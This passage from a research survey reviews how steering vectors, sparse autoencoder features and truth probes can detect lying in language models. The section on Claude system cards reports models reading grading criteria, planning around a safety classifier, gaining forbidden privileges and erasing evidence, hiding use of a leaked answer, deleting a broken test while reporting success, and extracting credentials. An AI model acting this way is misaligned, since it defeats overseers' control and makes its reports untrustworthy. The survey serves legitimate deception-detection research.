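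Removing a direction is more informative, because the effect depends on what the model was doing with it. If v has length 1, the share of the difference between a lie and an honest answer that travels along v is roughly

(g·v) × [(h_lie − h_honest)·v] / [g·(h_lie − h_honest)]

This is 0 for v = (1, 0) and 1 for v = (0, 1), although both vectors steer equally well. Removing a direction that matters can have no detectable effect if other components compensate, which may be why silencing the shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B had none.

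A steering experiment also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size, since adding any large vector might disturb the model. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√n, or 0.014 when n is 5,000. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured a spread of 0.014 in the cosines between random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B. Random vectors therefore barely overlap g, and the overlap is negative as often as positive. If they consistently shift answers one way, the likely cause is general disruption. If v has a larger effect than random vectors do, that shows only that v overlaps g more than chance would predict.

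The remaining check is to measure what else steering changes. A vector that overlaps g may also make the model more negative, more disobedient or more likely to use certain words. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, asks whether honesty steering changes the model's representation of a concept or only raises or lowers the next-token probabilities of words associated with deception. The proposed test separates the part of the vector that the output stage maps directly to those words from the part that later layers process.

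### The first honesty vectors

Honesty steering goes back to *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023). They ran chat models on true statements, instructing them to be honest in some runs and dishonest in others, and extracted the main direction along which the activations differed. This direction distinguished held-out honest runs from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy. Adding it made a model tell the truth even when it was prompted to lie. Subtracting it made an honest model lie, for instance by saying that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

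They also tried steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A fixed vector raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4%. A vector computed separately for each question raised it to 54.0%. To compute that vector, they ran the model on the question with a request for a truthful answer and with a request for an untruthful one. We would expect this result if g changes with the context, so that no fixed vector overlaps well with g in every context.

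Zou and colleagues were clear that steering is only one kind of evidence. They list four:

- **Correlation:** the direction predicts the concept.
- **Manipulation:** strengthening or suppressing it changes behaviour.
- **Termination:** removing it makes performance worse, which suggests that it is necessary.
- **Recovery:** putting it back after removing the concept restores performance, which suggests that it is sufficient.

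They mostly ran the first two, but they also tried removal in one experiment on utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for someone. A direction from logistic regression predicted utility best, yet adding it changed the model's writing little or not at all. A direction based on the difference between two prompts predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. As in the two-entry example, a vector can control the answer without being needed for it.

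One likely reason the best predictor steered so badly is that a probe uses some entries only to cancel noise. Suppose the activation is h = (d + kn, n), where *d* is 1 for deception and 0 for honesty, and *n* depends on something irrelevant, such as the topic. The weights w = (1, −k) recover *d* perfectly. But changing *d* alone moves the activation along (1, 0), and the cosine between that direction and w is 1/√(1 + k²). If k is 5, this is about 0.2, so adding w mostly changes how the model represents the topic. If topics are balanced between the honest and deceptive examples, subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gives (1, 0), which is a better steering vector here.

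Luikham found a similar split between token positions in Llama-3.1-70B. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). Directions from the reply, where probes worked very well, were less reliable. Subtracting one of these at half strength lowered the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.3 out of 100, but subtracting it at full strength raised the score to 20.4, although the text remained coherent. Random vectors at full strength gave averages between 4.1 and 10.5, so the increase was larger than ordinary disruption would explain. The linear approximation evidently fails at full strength.

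### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues asked whether directions that detect many kinds of falsehood also steer well. Their data covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added sycophantic lies, several existing deception tests, and statements made after an instruction to act dishonestly. In that last set, they counted a *true* statement as the lie because it defied the user's expectation.

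In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the statements with inverted expectations. To separate general directions from specific ones, the researchers used repeated removal:

1. Train a probe on all the data together. Its weights give the first general direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation and train another probe on what is left. Repeating this gives five general directions at right angles to one another.
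3. Delete these, then find and delete directions that only some kinds of data share.
4. Train on a single kind. The resulting direction carries information that the general ones did not.

The first general direction classified every kind well, with accuracies from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. Most specific directions were accurate on their own kind and near 50% on the others. In another experiment, the researchers erased the information about one kind of truth and trained new probes on the rest. The new probes still worked on their training data but transferred to only some kinds. So there are also directions of intermediate generality. A simple model fitted to the results suggests that groups of three to six kinds share most of the information.

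Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the target data. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation, while a weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The weighting discounts directions along which activations hardly vary, because these have little effect on a probe's score. Steering adds the whole vector, including parts that detection tests don't measure, so two probes can be interchangeable as detectors and still steer differently.

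The steering test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Ying and colleagues added each direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. If the model favoured the correct answer by 10 to 1, these shifts would make the odds about 10.5 to 1 and 9.3 to 1. Effects were larger on the questions where the model was already most confident, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong one more.

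The general direction detects deception in a wide range of cases but steers the model the wrong way. Ying and colleagues point out that this direction mixes facts with sycophancy, while the questions test factual knowledge, which could explain the mismatch. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which supports this explanation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason. Steering works more reliably when the differences between individual training pairs point the same way, and pooling very different kinds of data probably reduces that agreement.

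Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. This can't be literally true of the directions they tested, because their procedure puts each specific direction at right angles to the general one, and no sum of such vectors can produce the general direction. It could still be true of the directions that separate probes would find before the general component is removed.

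The researchers call these effects modest, and they report no comparison with random vectors. The questions also gave the model no reason to lie, so the experiment measures how the directions affect the model's preference for correct answers. It provides only indirect evidence about whether they could stop the model from deceiving someone.

### Overriding an instruction to conceal

*Caught and Corrected* (Glover, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its 48 scenarios give a model an inconvenient fact and a reason to hide it. In one, a sales assistant knows that a battery is defective. In another, an AI agent has to report its own high error rate. The original scenarios don't tell the model to lie. Another model graded about 6,900 replies, and Glover subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one at a single layer. The resulting direction separated deceptive from honest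 replies to the same scenario with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.97.

For the steering test, Glover added an explicit instruction to keep the problem hidden. Without steering, between 0% and 7% of replies were honest. Pushing the activations away from deception raised the share of honest replies to 77%, 89% and 99% in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and to 88% in Llama-3.3-70B. Adding a request for honesty to the prompt, instead of steering, produced honest replies only 1% to 11% of the time.

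This doesn't contradict the result from Ying and colleagues, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Ying and colleagues | Glover |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Many kinds of truth and falsehood, separated by repeated removal | Replies in which models chose to hide a problem |
| Test | Factual questions with no reason to lie | Scenarios with an instruction to hide a problem |
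| Where the truth comes from | What the model learned in training | The conversation itself |
| Measure | Small changes in probability | Share of replies graded honest |
| Room for improvement | Little on most questions, since the model usually favours the correct answer | Almost the full range |

Glover's direction is specific by the standards of Ying and colleagues. Glover derived it from concealment and tested it on concealment, and it almost exactly matches a direction built only from concealment grades (cosine 0.98 to 1.00). Both results therefore fit the idea that a direction steers best in the setting that produced it. A good way to test this idea would be to try Glover's direction on factual questions and the general truth direction on the defective battery.

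The success of steering may also depend on tuning. Glover could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could steer from only 3 to 9 of them. Steering too strongly made the 4-billion-parameter model repeat itself incoherently. In the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the most effective vector came from grades for falsehood alone, so the best results don't all come from the same kind of direction. By contrast, in the small models in *Rift*, adding a deception direction made the text less coherent, and subtracting it didn't restore truthful output.

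Glover's examples raise doubts about what the vector changes. In one, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months and has a confirmed defect. The steered model admitted the defect, but also claimed that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grader scored this reply as 0% deceptive. In the other example, the steered model disclosed the true error rate of 12%, then added that this figure seemed to be a measurement error. The vector clearly makes models disclose problems, but it is less clear that it makes them accurate. A vector that simply encouraged bad news might have produced much the same reply about the battery.

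### Random pushes and unstable lies

Glover reports no test with random vectors, and Luikham's results show why one is needed. Luikham steered the model in scenarios where it had spontaneously fabricated something. With the two deception directions, 97% and 86% of the replies became honest, but with random vectors an average of 35% did too. Someone who tested only the deception directions would have attributed the whole effect to them. Some replies might have become honest without any steering, because Luikham chose only scenarios in which the model had fabricated something the first time.

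Instructed lies were much more resistant to random vectors, which left the average fabrication score between 83 and 92, compared with 91 without steering. The best deception direction cut it to 7. Glover's test also included an instruction to conceal, so general disruption probably doesn't explain most of Glover's result either.

Spontaneous deception may be easy to disrupt because it is less stable than honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. They paraphrased the dilemma, sampled new reasoning, or added random noise to the activations while the model reasoned. In each case, recommendations to deceive flipped more often than recommendations to be honest. Noise mostly had no effect when the model had to answer immediately, perhaps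 because the noise could not accumulate.

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of activation space. But part of the asymmetry follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a model recommends deception in some dilemma with probability p. If we sample twice, the chance of deception followed by honesty is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of honesty followed by deception. Across the whole dataset, we therefore expect equally many flips each way. But the flip *rate* divides these by the number of initial answers of each type, so

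flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = share honest / share deceptive

The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases even without reasoning. At that rate, resampling alone would make deceptive answers flip four times as often as honest ones, whatever the shape of activation space. The same argument applies to paraphrases if the original wording is one of many equivalent versions.

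Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem with a different experiment. They took pairs of reasoning runs that ended in the same recommendation and moved gradually from one run's final activation to the other's. Gemma 3 12B kept its recommendation along all 192 paths between honest runs, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive runs. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 294 of 294 for honest runs and 146 of 294 for deceptive ones. Two smaller models showed no difference until the researchers added noise. This is better evidence that deceptive answers are fragile in some models, although the models were recommending deception rather than carrying it out.

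If steering in almost any direction can make a model more honest, making an honest model lie is stronger evidence about a direction than making a lying model honest. Luikham's results are encouraging because, when the prompt called for honesty, the best direction raised the average fabrication score from 0.4 to 78.3, while random vectors at the same strength left it at 0.7 or below.

### Steering towards honesty, or towards something related

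A steering vector that changes a model's behavior more than random vectors do may still work through a concept other than the intended one. Luo and colleagues tested this with a vector meant to make models stick to the truth when a user is wrong. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user says something false and one in which the user is right. An honest model should correct the first user and agree with the second.

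In all four tests (two models, each scored in two ways), the vector increased support for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also reduced support for the correct answer when the user was right, as we would expect from a vector that makes the model oppose the user. The results were better when people rated free-form replies from one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It stated the correct fact more often in both cases, by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right.

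Luo and colleagues also compared the vector with 960 other directions, scaling each so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. Random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector produced 73%, so a direction can evidently steer quite well even when only about 9% of its squared length (the cosine squared) lies along the vector.

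Xu and Sun (2026) propose a more demanding control in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They compare a steering vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on welfare, and scored each reply for its use of each theory. Asking for one theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. But the two vectors moved both scores in much the same way, and sometimes produced exactly the same reply.

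We can write the two vectors as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where *s* is what they share and *d* is what distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. Most of the rest corresponded to a general request to apply some ethical theory. The method isn't always this unspecific, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did move replies in different directions.

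Honesty vectors usually come from contrasting honest examples with dishonest ones, so anything the two sets share (*s*) cancels: (s + d) − (s − d) = 2d. But *d* includes every difference between the sets, such as obedience or willingness to share bad news, as well as honesty. For Glover's scenarios, a good control would be a vector that makes the model more pessimistic. If it produced as many honest replies as the honesty vector, the original result would be weak evidence about honesty in particular.

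Steering shows that a direction can control a model's answer, which probing alone can't show. That may be enough for a developer who wants more candid replies. But someone building a detector needs to know when the model's activations move along that direction without intervention, and whether they do so only when the model is deceiving. Steering can't show this, because the experimenter sets how far the activations move.

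## Do features labelled "deception" fire only when a model deceives?

Researchers can record sparse autoencoder features while a model works normally, which seems to avoid the main weakness of steering experiments. The features also come with labels. How useful it is to see "deception and manipulation" listed as active depends on how the feature got that label, even though the list looks much like the output of a finished lie detector.

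### How a feature gets its name

In a simple sparse autoencoder, the strength of feature i in an activation h is

z_i = max(0, e_i·h + k_i)

where training sets the vector e_i and the constant k_i.

To name the feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages where z_i is highest. A person or, more often, a language model looks for what these passages have in common and writes a short label. Many tools also list the words whose scores the feature raises most.

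A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is most active. It can be assigned without checking how often the feature is weakly active on unrelated text, or how often it stays at zero while a model lies. In a large text collection, most passages about deception were written by people describing it, as in novels and fraud warnings. A feature that responds to all of these may deserve the label "deception" even if it has never been active during one of the model's own lies. It may also respond to a refusal, since "I can't help you mislead your customers" is about deception too.

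A feature with this label could have at least three roles, which would respond differently to steering:

| Role | When it would be active | Likely effect of suppressing it | Likely effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing the concept | Novels, fraud warnings, refusals, some lies | Less talk about deception | More talk about deception |
| Recognising that an act would be deceptive | Before a lie, or before a refusal to lie | The model overlooks the problem | Refusal or admission |
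| Taking part in the deception | During lies | Fewer lies | More lies |

One feature can have several of these roles, and features with each of the three roles may be active during the same lie. Only those with the third role help produce the lie.

### Lies that leave the labelled features inactive

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled features on lies told in a game. They gave each model an invented history of a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a board game with secret factions. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which faction the model belongs to. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, and a rule against lying has no force because the next president can pardon the liar. Each of the 38 models played between 2 and 30 trials and lied at least once.

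The researchers then examined lies by Gemma 2 using GemmaScope, a public set of sparse autoencoders whose features have automatically generated labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the features they expected to be active, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. But the game involves secret roles, so that feature could be active whether or not the player lies. It would need testing on players who admit their faction.

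They also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with features from the interpretability company Goodfire. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model led the slugs but claimed to be a snail. It kept lying whichever deception-related feature they tried, whether they turned it down to −1 or up to +1. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked on at least some topics.

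So probably no single one of these features is necessary for the lie, though each might still contribute if others can compensate for it. The prompt also included the instruction to play "RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", so the model might represent little of the lie as betrayal or misinformation. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of feature activity across 149 insider-trading prompts. The patterns separated cases where Llama made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. The researchers take this as a sign that unlabelled activations contain useful information even when the labels fail. They may be right, but making a trade differs from refusing one in much more than honesty. The features that best separated the two groups included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade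 execution code patterns", which we would expect to be active whenever a reply contains an order to buy shares.

### The same features and claims of consciousness

Steering a feature can change a model's other answers even if it doesn't stop the model from lying. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features. One had the same label as a feature DeLeeuw's team had tried, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They first told the model to keep its attention on its own attention, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was conscious.

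In each trial, Berg and colleagues steered the model with two to four features related to deception or role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that if the model were role-playing when it made these claims, amplifying the features should have made the claims more frequent. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* being conscious.

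Their best support for this comes from the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. But both scores come from steered versions of the model, so the gap could come entirely from amplification making its answers worse, and suppression might not make the unsteered model's answers any more honest.

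Another explanation is that suppressing the features may just weaken the model's training to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues tested a broad form of this explanation by steering the same features while asking the model for violent, sexual and other content that safety training discourages, and found little systematic change. Steering also produced no claims of experience when the earlier prompt was about Roman history or consciousness as a general idea, which counts against a general tendency to say "yes". But a model can have separate trained responses to questions about consciousness and to requests for violent content, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out some interference with training.

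No one knows independently whether either answer about consciousness is a lie, so this experiment can't validate the "deception" label. Using the features to decide which answer is honest assumes the label is already correct. At least one label, read literally, also suggests the opposite of the observed effect. Amplifying the feature labelled "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" made the model less likely to claim consciousness, although we might expect a model hiding its artificial nature to claim it more.

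### What was active during Claude's cover-ups

Anthropic has used features on a much larger scale. Its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the tools Anthropic used to investigate particular behaviours. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using them to search transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning.

The company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It used contrasting pairs of examples to find features for concepts chosen beforehand, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, then added features that had stood out in earlier investigations. The search had four steps:

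1. Record each feature's highest activation anywhere in a transcript, and flag the transcript if this falls in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
2. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups.
3. Discard groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a character who invokes it.
4. Select the groups with the most concerning behaviour for people to read.

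The third step deals directly with novels and fraud warnings. It relies on another model to read the transcript, because the feature's activity doesn't show which role the feature has.

The table gives some of the episodes that Anthropic found in this search or examined separately. Most involved early versions of the model.

| What the model did | Features active at the time |
|---|---|
| Searched the file system for grading criteria | "Strategic manipulation" |
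| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" |
| Planned a way round a safety classifier that had blocked a permissions setting | Policy violation, evasion and secrecy |
| Used a configuration file to gain forbidden privileges, then erased the evidence | Backdoors and malware at first, then concealment and strategic manipulation |
| Used an answer it wasn't supposed to see, and disguised how precisely it knew it | Cheating and privileged information at first, then avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation |

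The last case is the most informative because the features changed during the episode. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active while it wrote the query, which suggests that the access was accidental. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion were active later, when the model widened its confidence interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Comparing moments within one transcript keeps the task and instructions the same, although the leaked answer also changed what the model was reading and writing about.

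The case of the blocked permissions setting is harder to interpret. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Secrecy features were active as it wrote this plan in a comment, though the text didn't mention secrecy. Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features track the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. The verbalizer can invent details, so its descriptions are not conclusive either, but a "secrecy" feature seems to have been active here without a clear intention to deceive.

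An autoencoder can also lack a relevant feature. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for "self-aware rule breaking" was active. The verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned how a grader might react, but Anthropic found no matching feature and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn one.

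#### The missing comparison

These episodes show that features with suggestive names are active during some bad behaviour. To know how specific they are to that behaviour, we would also need to know how often they are active when the model does similar work honestly. The top-1% threshold compares each transcript with a reference set that isn't matched for the task. A transcript about repairing a security system might exceed the threshold because most of the reference transcripts have nothing to do with security.

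Anthropic did make a matched comparison for another group of signals, using the steps before a destructive action and the steps before a harmless pause to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, while directions for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active. A similar comparison for concealment features would be useful, for example between a model that hides a leaked answer and one that reports it.

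People can easily read too much into a list of active features. A large autoencoder has many thousands of features, and someone who already knows that a transcript contains a cover-up may notice "avoiding suspicion" and pass over dozens of less interesting labels. Choosing the features beforehand, as Anthropic mostly did for its large search, reduces this problem.

### Features that can restrain an act

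Anthropic's steering experiments show that one feature can play both of the first two roles in the table. In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. If the feature only helped the model carry out the extraction, amplifying it should have made the model search more for credentials.

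Moderately amplifying the feature strongly reduced the model's searching through its supervisor's memory, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model no longer considered it and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and stronger amplification then made it less common.

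We can make sense of this by splitting the probability of the action in two:

P(acts) = P(considers the action) × P(goes ahead after considering it)

The table uses invented numbers to show how one feature could produce the whole pattern.

| Steering | Considers it | Goes ahead after considering it | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mildly amplified | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
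| Strongly amplified | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The feature makes the idea more available and also makes the model more likely to reject it. Anthropic similarly proposes that such features represent both the content of a forbidden act and a negative association with it, and that a strong enough association triggers guilt or refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense. The refusals are much stronger evidence, because even the three closest directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

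This also suggests that amplifying deception features in Berg and colleagues' experiment may have made the model more cautious about a claim it had been trained to avoid, rather than more deceptive. This wouldn't explain the lower TruthfulQA score by itself, but it shows why the direction of a steering effect doesn't reveal whether an answer is honest.

A detector based on the "unsafe and risky code" feature could therefore give its strongest warning just before the model rightly refuses a request. The feature's role may also change, since Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. Researchers would have to recheck the feature's label and the detector's threshold on each new version of a model.

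### Later system cards

In *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Molyneux picks out a feature labelled "framing, spin, and deceptive misrepresentation". This label is closer to what a deception detector needs, but a careful discussion of political spin would presumably fit it too.

In its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies a stricter standard than whether a feature is active. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores internal states from 1 to 10. A state can score above 5 only if internal evidence connects it to a concrete choice or action. On this scale, 43% of transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and acting on that, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

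This is a sensible way to separate representing a concept from using it, and the same scale could apply to concealment. But the connection is still a judgement about what happened in one transcript, and it doesn't show what the model would have done without the state. Similarly, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour.

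Anthropic suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse, while the effect on deception was small. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or none that were statistically clear. A similar experiment on concealment features, using matched honest and deceptive transcripts, would help to show whether those features contribute to deception or only accompany it.

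### Choosing what to read, or raising an alarm

A feature can help people find deceptive transcripts even if most of the transcripts it flags are harmless. According to kenhuangus, in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, early versions of Mythos Preview covered up rule violations in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Suppose there are 10 cover-ups in a million transcripts, and a feature flags 1% of all transcripts but half of the cover-ups. People who read the 10,000 flagged transcripts will find five cover-ups, 50 times as many as they would find on average in 10,000 random transcripts.

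As an automatic alarm, the same feature would be wrong 9,995 times out of 10,000. Using many features makes this worse. If 50 features each independently flag a random 1% of transcripts, about 39% will receive at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but the large number of flags helps explain why Anthropic groups and filters the results before anyone reads them. Long transcripts also have more chances to reach a high maximum activation, so a fixed threshold will tend to flag long tasks more often than short ones.

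A reader can recover much of the context that a feature's label leaves out. For example, they can see that a "guilt" feature was active because a bug had removed the deletion tool, and can fix the bug. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way. It never used feature activity as a direct training signal, which avoids rewarding the model for hiding that activity.

It is less clear how much the features add to reading the text alone. In the leaked answer case, the model wrote out its plan to avoid suspicion, so a careful reader could have caught it without seeing the activations. The features contributed more in the permissions case, where the text didn't mention secrecy. A fair test would give two teams the same number of transcripts, one set chosen by features and the other by a language model that sees only the text, and compare how many cover-ups each team finds.

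Searching with features also gives only weak evidence that a model is honest. If the features are inactive during a lie, as they mostly were in DeLeeuw's game, nobody reads the transcript or learns that the search missed it. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reveal common failures of this kind, but even a large sample would probably contain no behaviour as rare as these cover-ups.

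## Can a detector compare what the model represents as true with what it says?

Searching for deception features assumes that something in the network marks an act as deceptive. A detector could avoid this assumption by comparing what the model represents as true (*b*), read from its activations, with what it states (*s*), read from its text, and flagging any difference. Neither reading requires a component used only for lying. Shared components may even help, because if the same attention heads retrieve "Canberra" in honest answers and in lies, a reading taken from those heads should work for both.

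### How the comparison would work

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The detector would take four steps:

1. A language model converts the answer into a claim, "Sydney is the capital", and records that the suspect asserted it (s = 1).
2. A probe reads from the suspect's activations whether it represents this claim as true (b = 0).
3. Ordinary code computes b + s − 2bs, which is 1 here.
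4. The detector raises an alarm.

The third step makes the comparison outside the network, so the probe only has to read *b*. This avoids the proven limit that no linear score can compute a mismatch from *b* and *s*. The detector would also not flag honest errors, because a model that has learned the wrong capital for a country represents its false answer as true. The black-box judge that did well in the July competition lacks this advantage because it compares answers with its own knowledge instead of the tested model's.

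This comparison is difficult because the probe must still read *b* correctly when the model lies. If the detector always reads *s* correctly, but the probe misreads *b* in a share r_h of honest answers and a share r_d of lies, the detector flags r_h of the honest answers and catches 1 − r_d of the lies. Researchers can easily measure r_h, but measuring r_d is much harder because it requires known lies. In the worst case, the probe's reading of *b* always matches what the model says, so the detector flags nothing even though the probe scores well on honest answers.

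### Finding truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read *b* using a probe trained without labels for which statements are true. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

For each question, they recorded the model's activations on one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They subtracted each group's average, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then fitted a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, minimising

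[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues call this method contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe's direction means "true", so they scored it using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. The lowest possible score is therefore 50%.

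Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In the test most relevant to lie detection, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This hardly misled most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model that was copying a pattern of mistakes, which is very different from having a reason to lie.

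### Properties that look like truth

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes meant to detect what a model represents as true fail in very basic ways. They trained probes on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with labeled statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still performed poorly when the training data also included 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative version of every test statement. CCS probes trained on statements and their negations scored between 50% and 57%.

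A probe can score below chance on negated statements if it detects whether a sentence mentions things that belong together. Such a probe classifies affirmative statements correctly, but negating a statement reverses its truth value without changing the things it mentions, so the probe gets negated statements wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that logical consistency can't single out truth. The probabilities that a sentence is true and that it is false add up to 1, but so do the probabilities of any property and its opposite, such as "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed". Labels don't fully solve this problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and for most of these, "true", "commonly believed" and "found in textbooks" coincide. They may not coincide for claims that people can't check, where a lie detector would be most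 valuable.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) made progress on negation by training probes on statements together with their opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes also weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" as the most probable country, even though it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated in two sets of negated statements (−0.63 and −0.89).

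They also showed that a truth direction can affect the model's judgements. Adding their best direction to false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats a false statement like a true one. Subtracting it from true statements to make the model treat them as false scored 0.97.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief. They also exclude false statements that a prompt requests, such as "Paris is in Egypt" after an instruction to answer incorrectly. That is reasonable for studying facts, but it leaves out cases a lie detector must handle. Moustafa and colleagues later dealt with negation more directly, describing a probe that uses one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. But von Klinski and colleagues report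 that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chat, where an instruction or a role may change what the model treats as the right answer.

### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. They mostly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

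The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They followed each question with "Yes" and then, separately, with "No", and recorded the model's activations as it read that word. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to predict whether the answer was correct. The resulting probe classifies answers whether or not the model would give them itself.

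If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the result for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher and negative when the ranking reverses.

#### Opposite day

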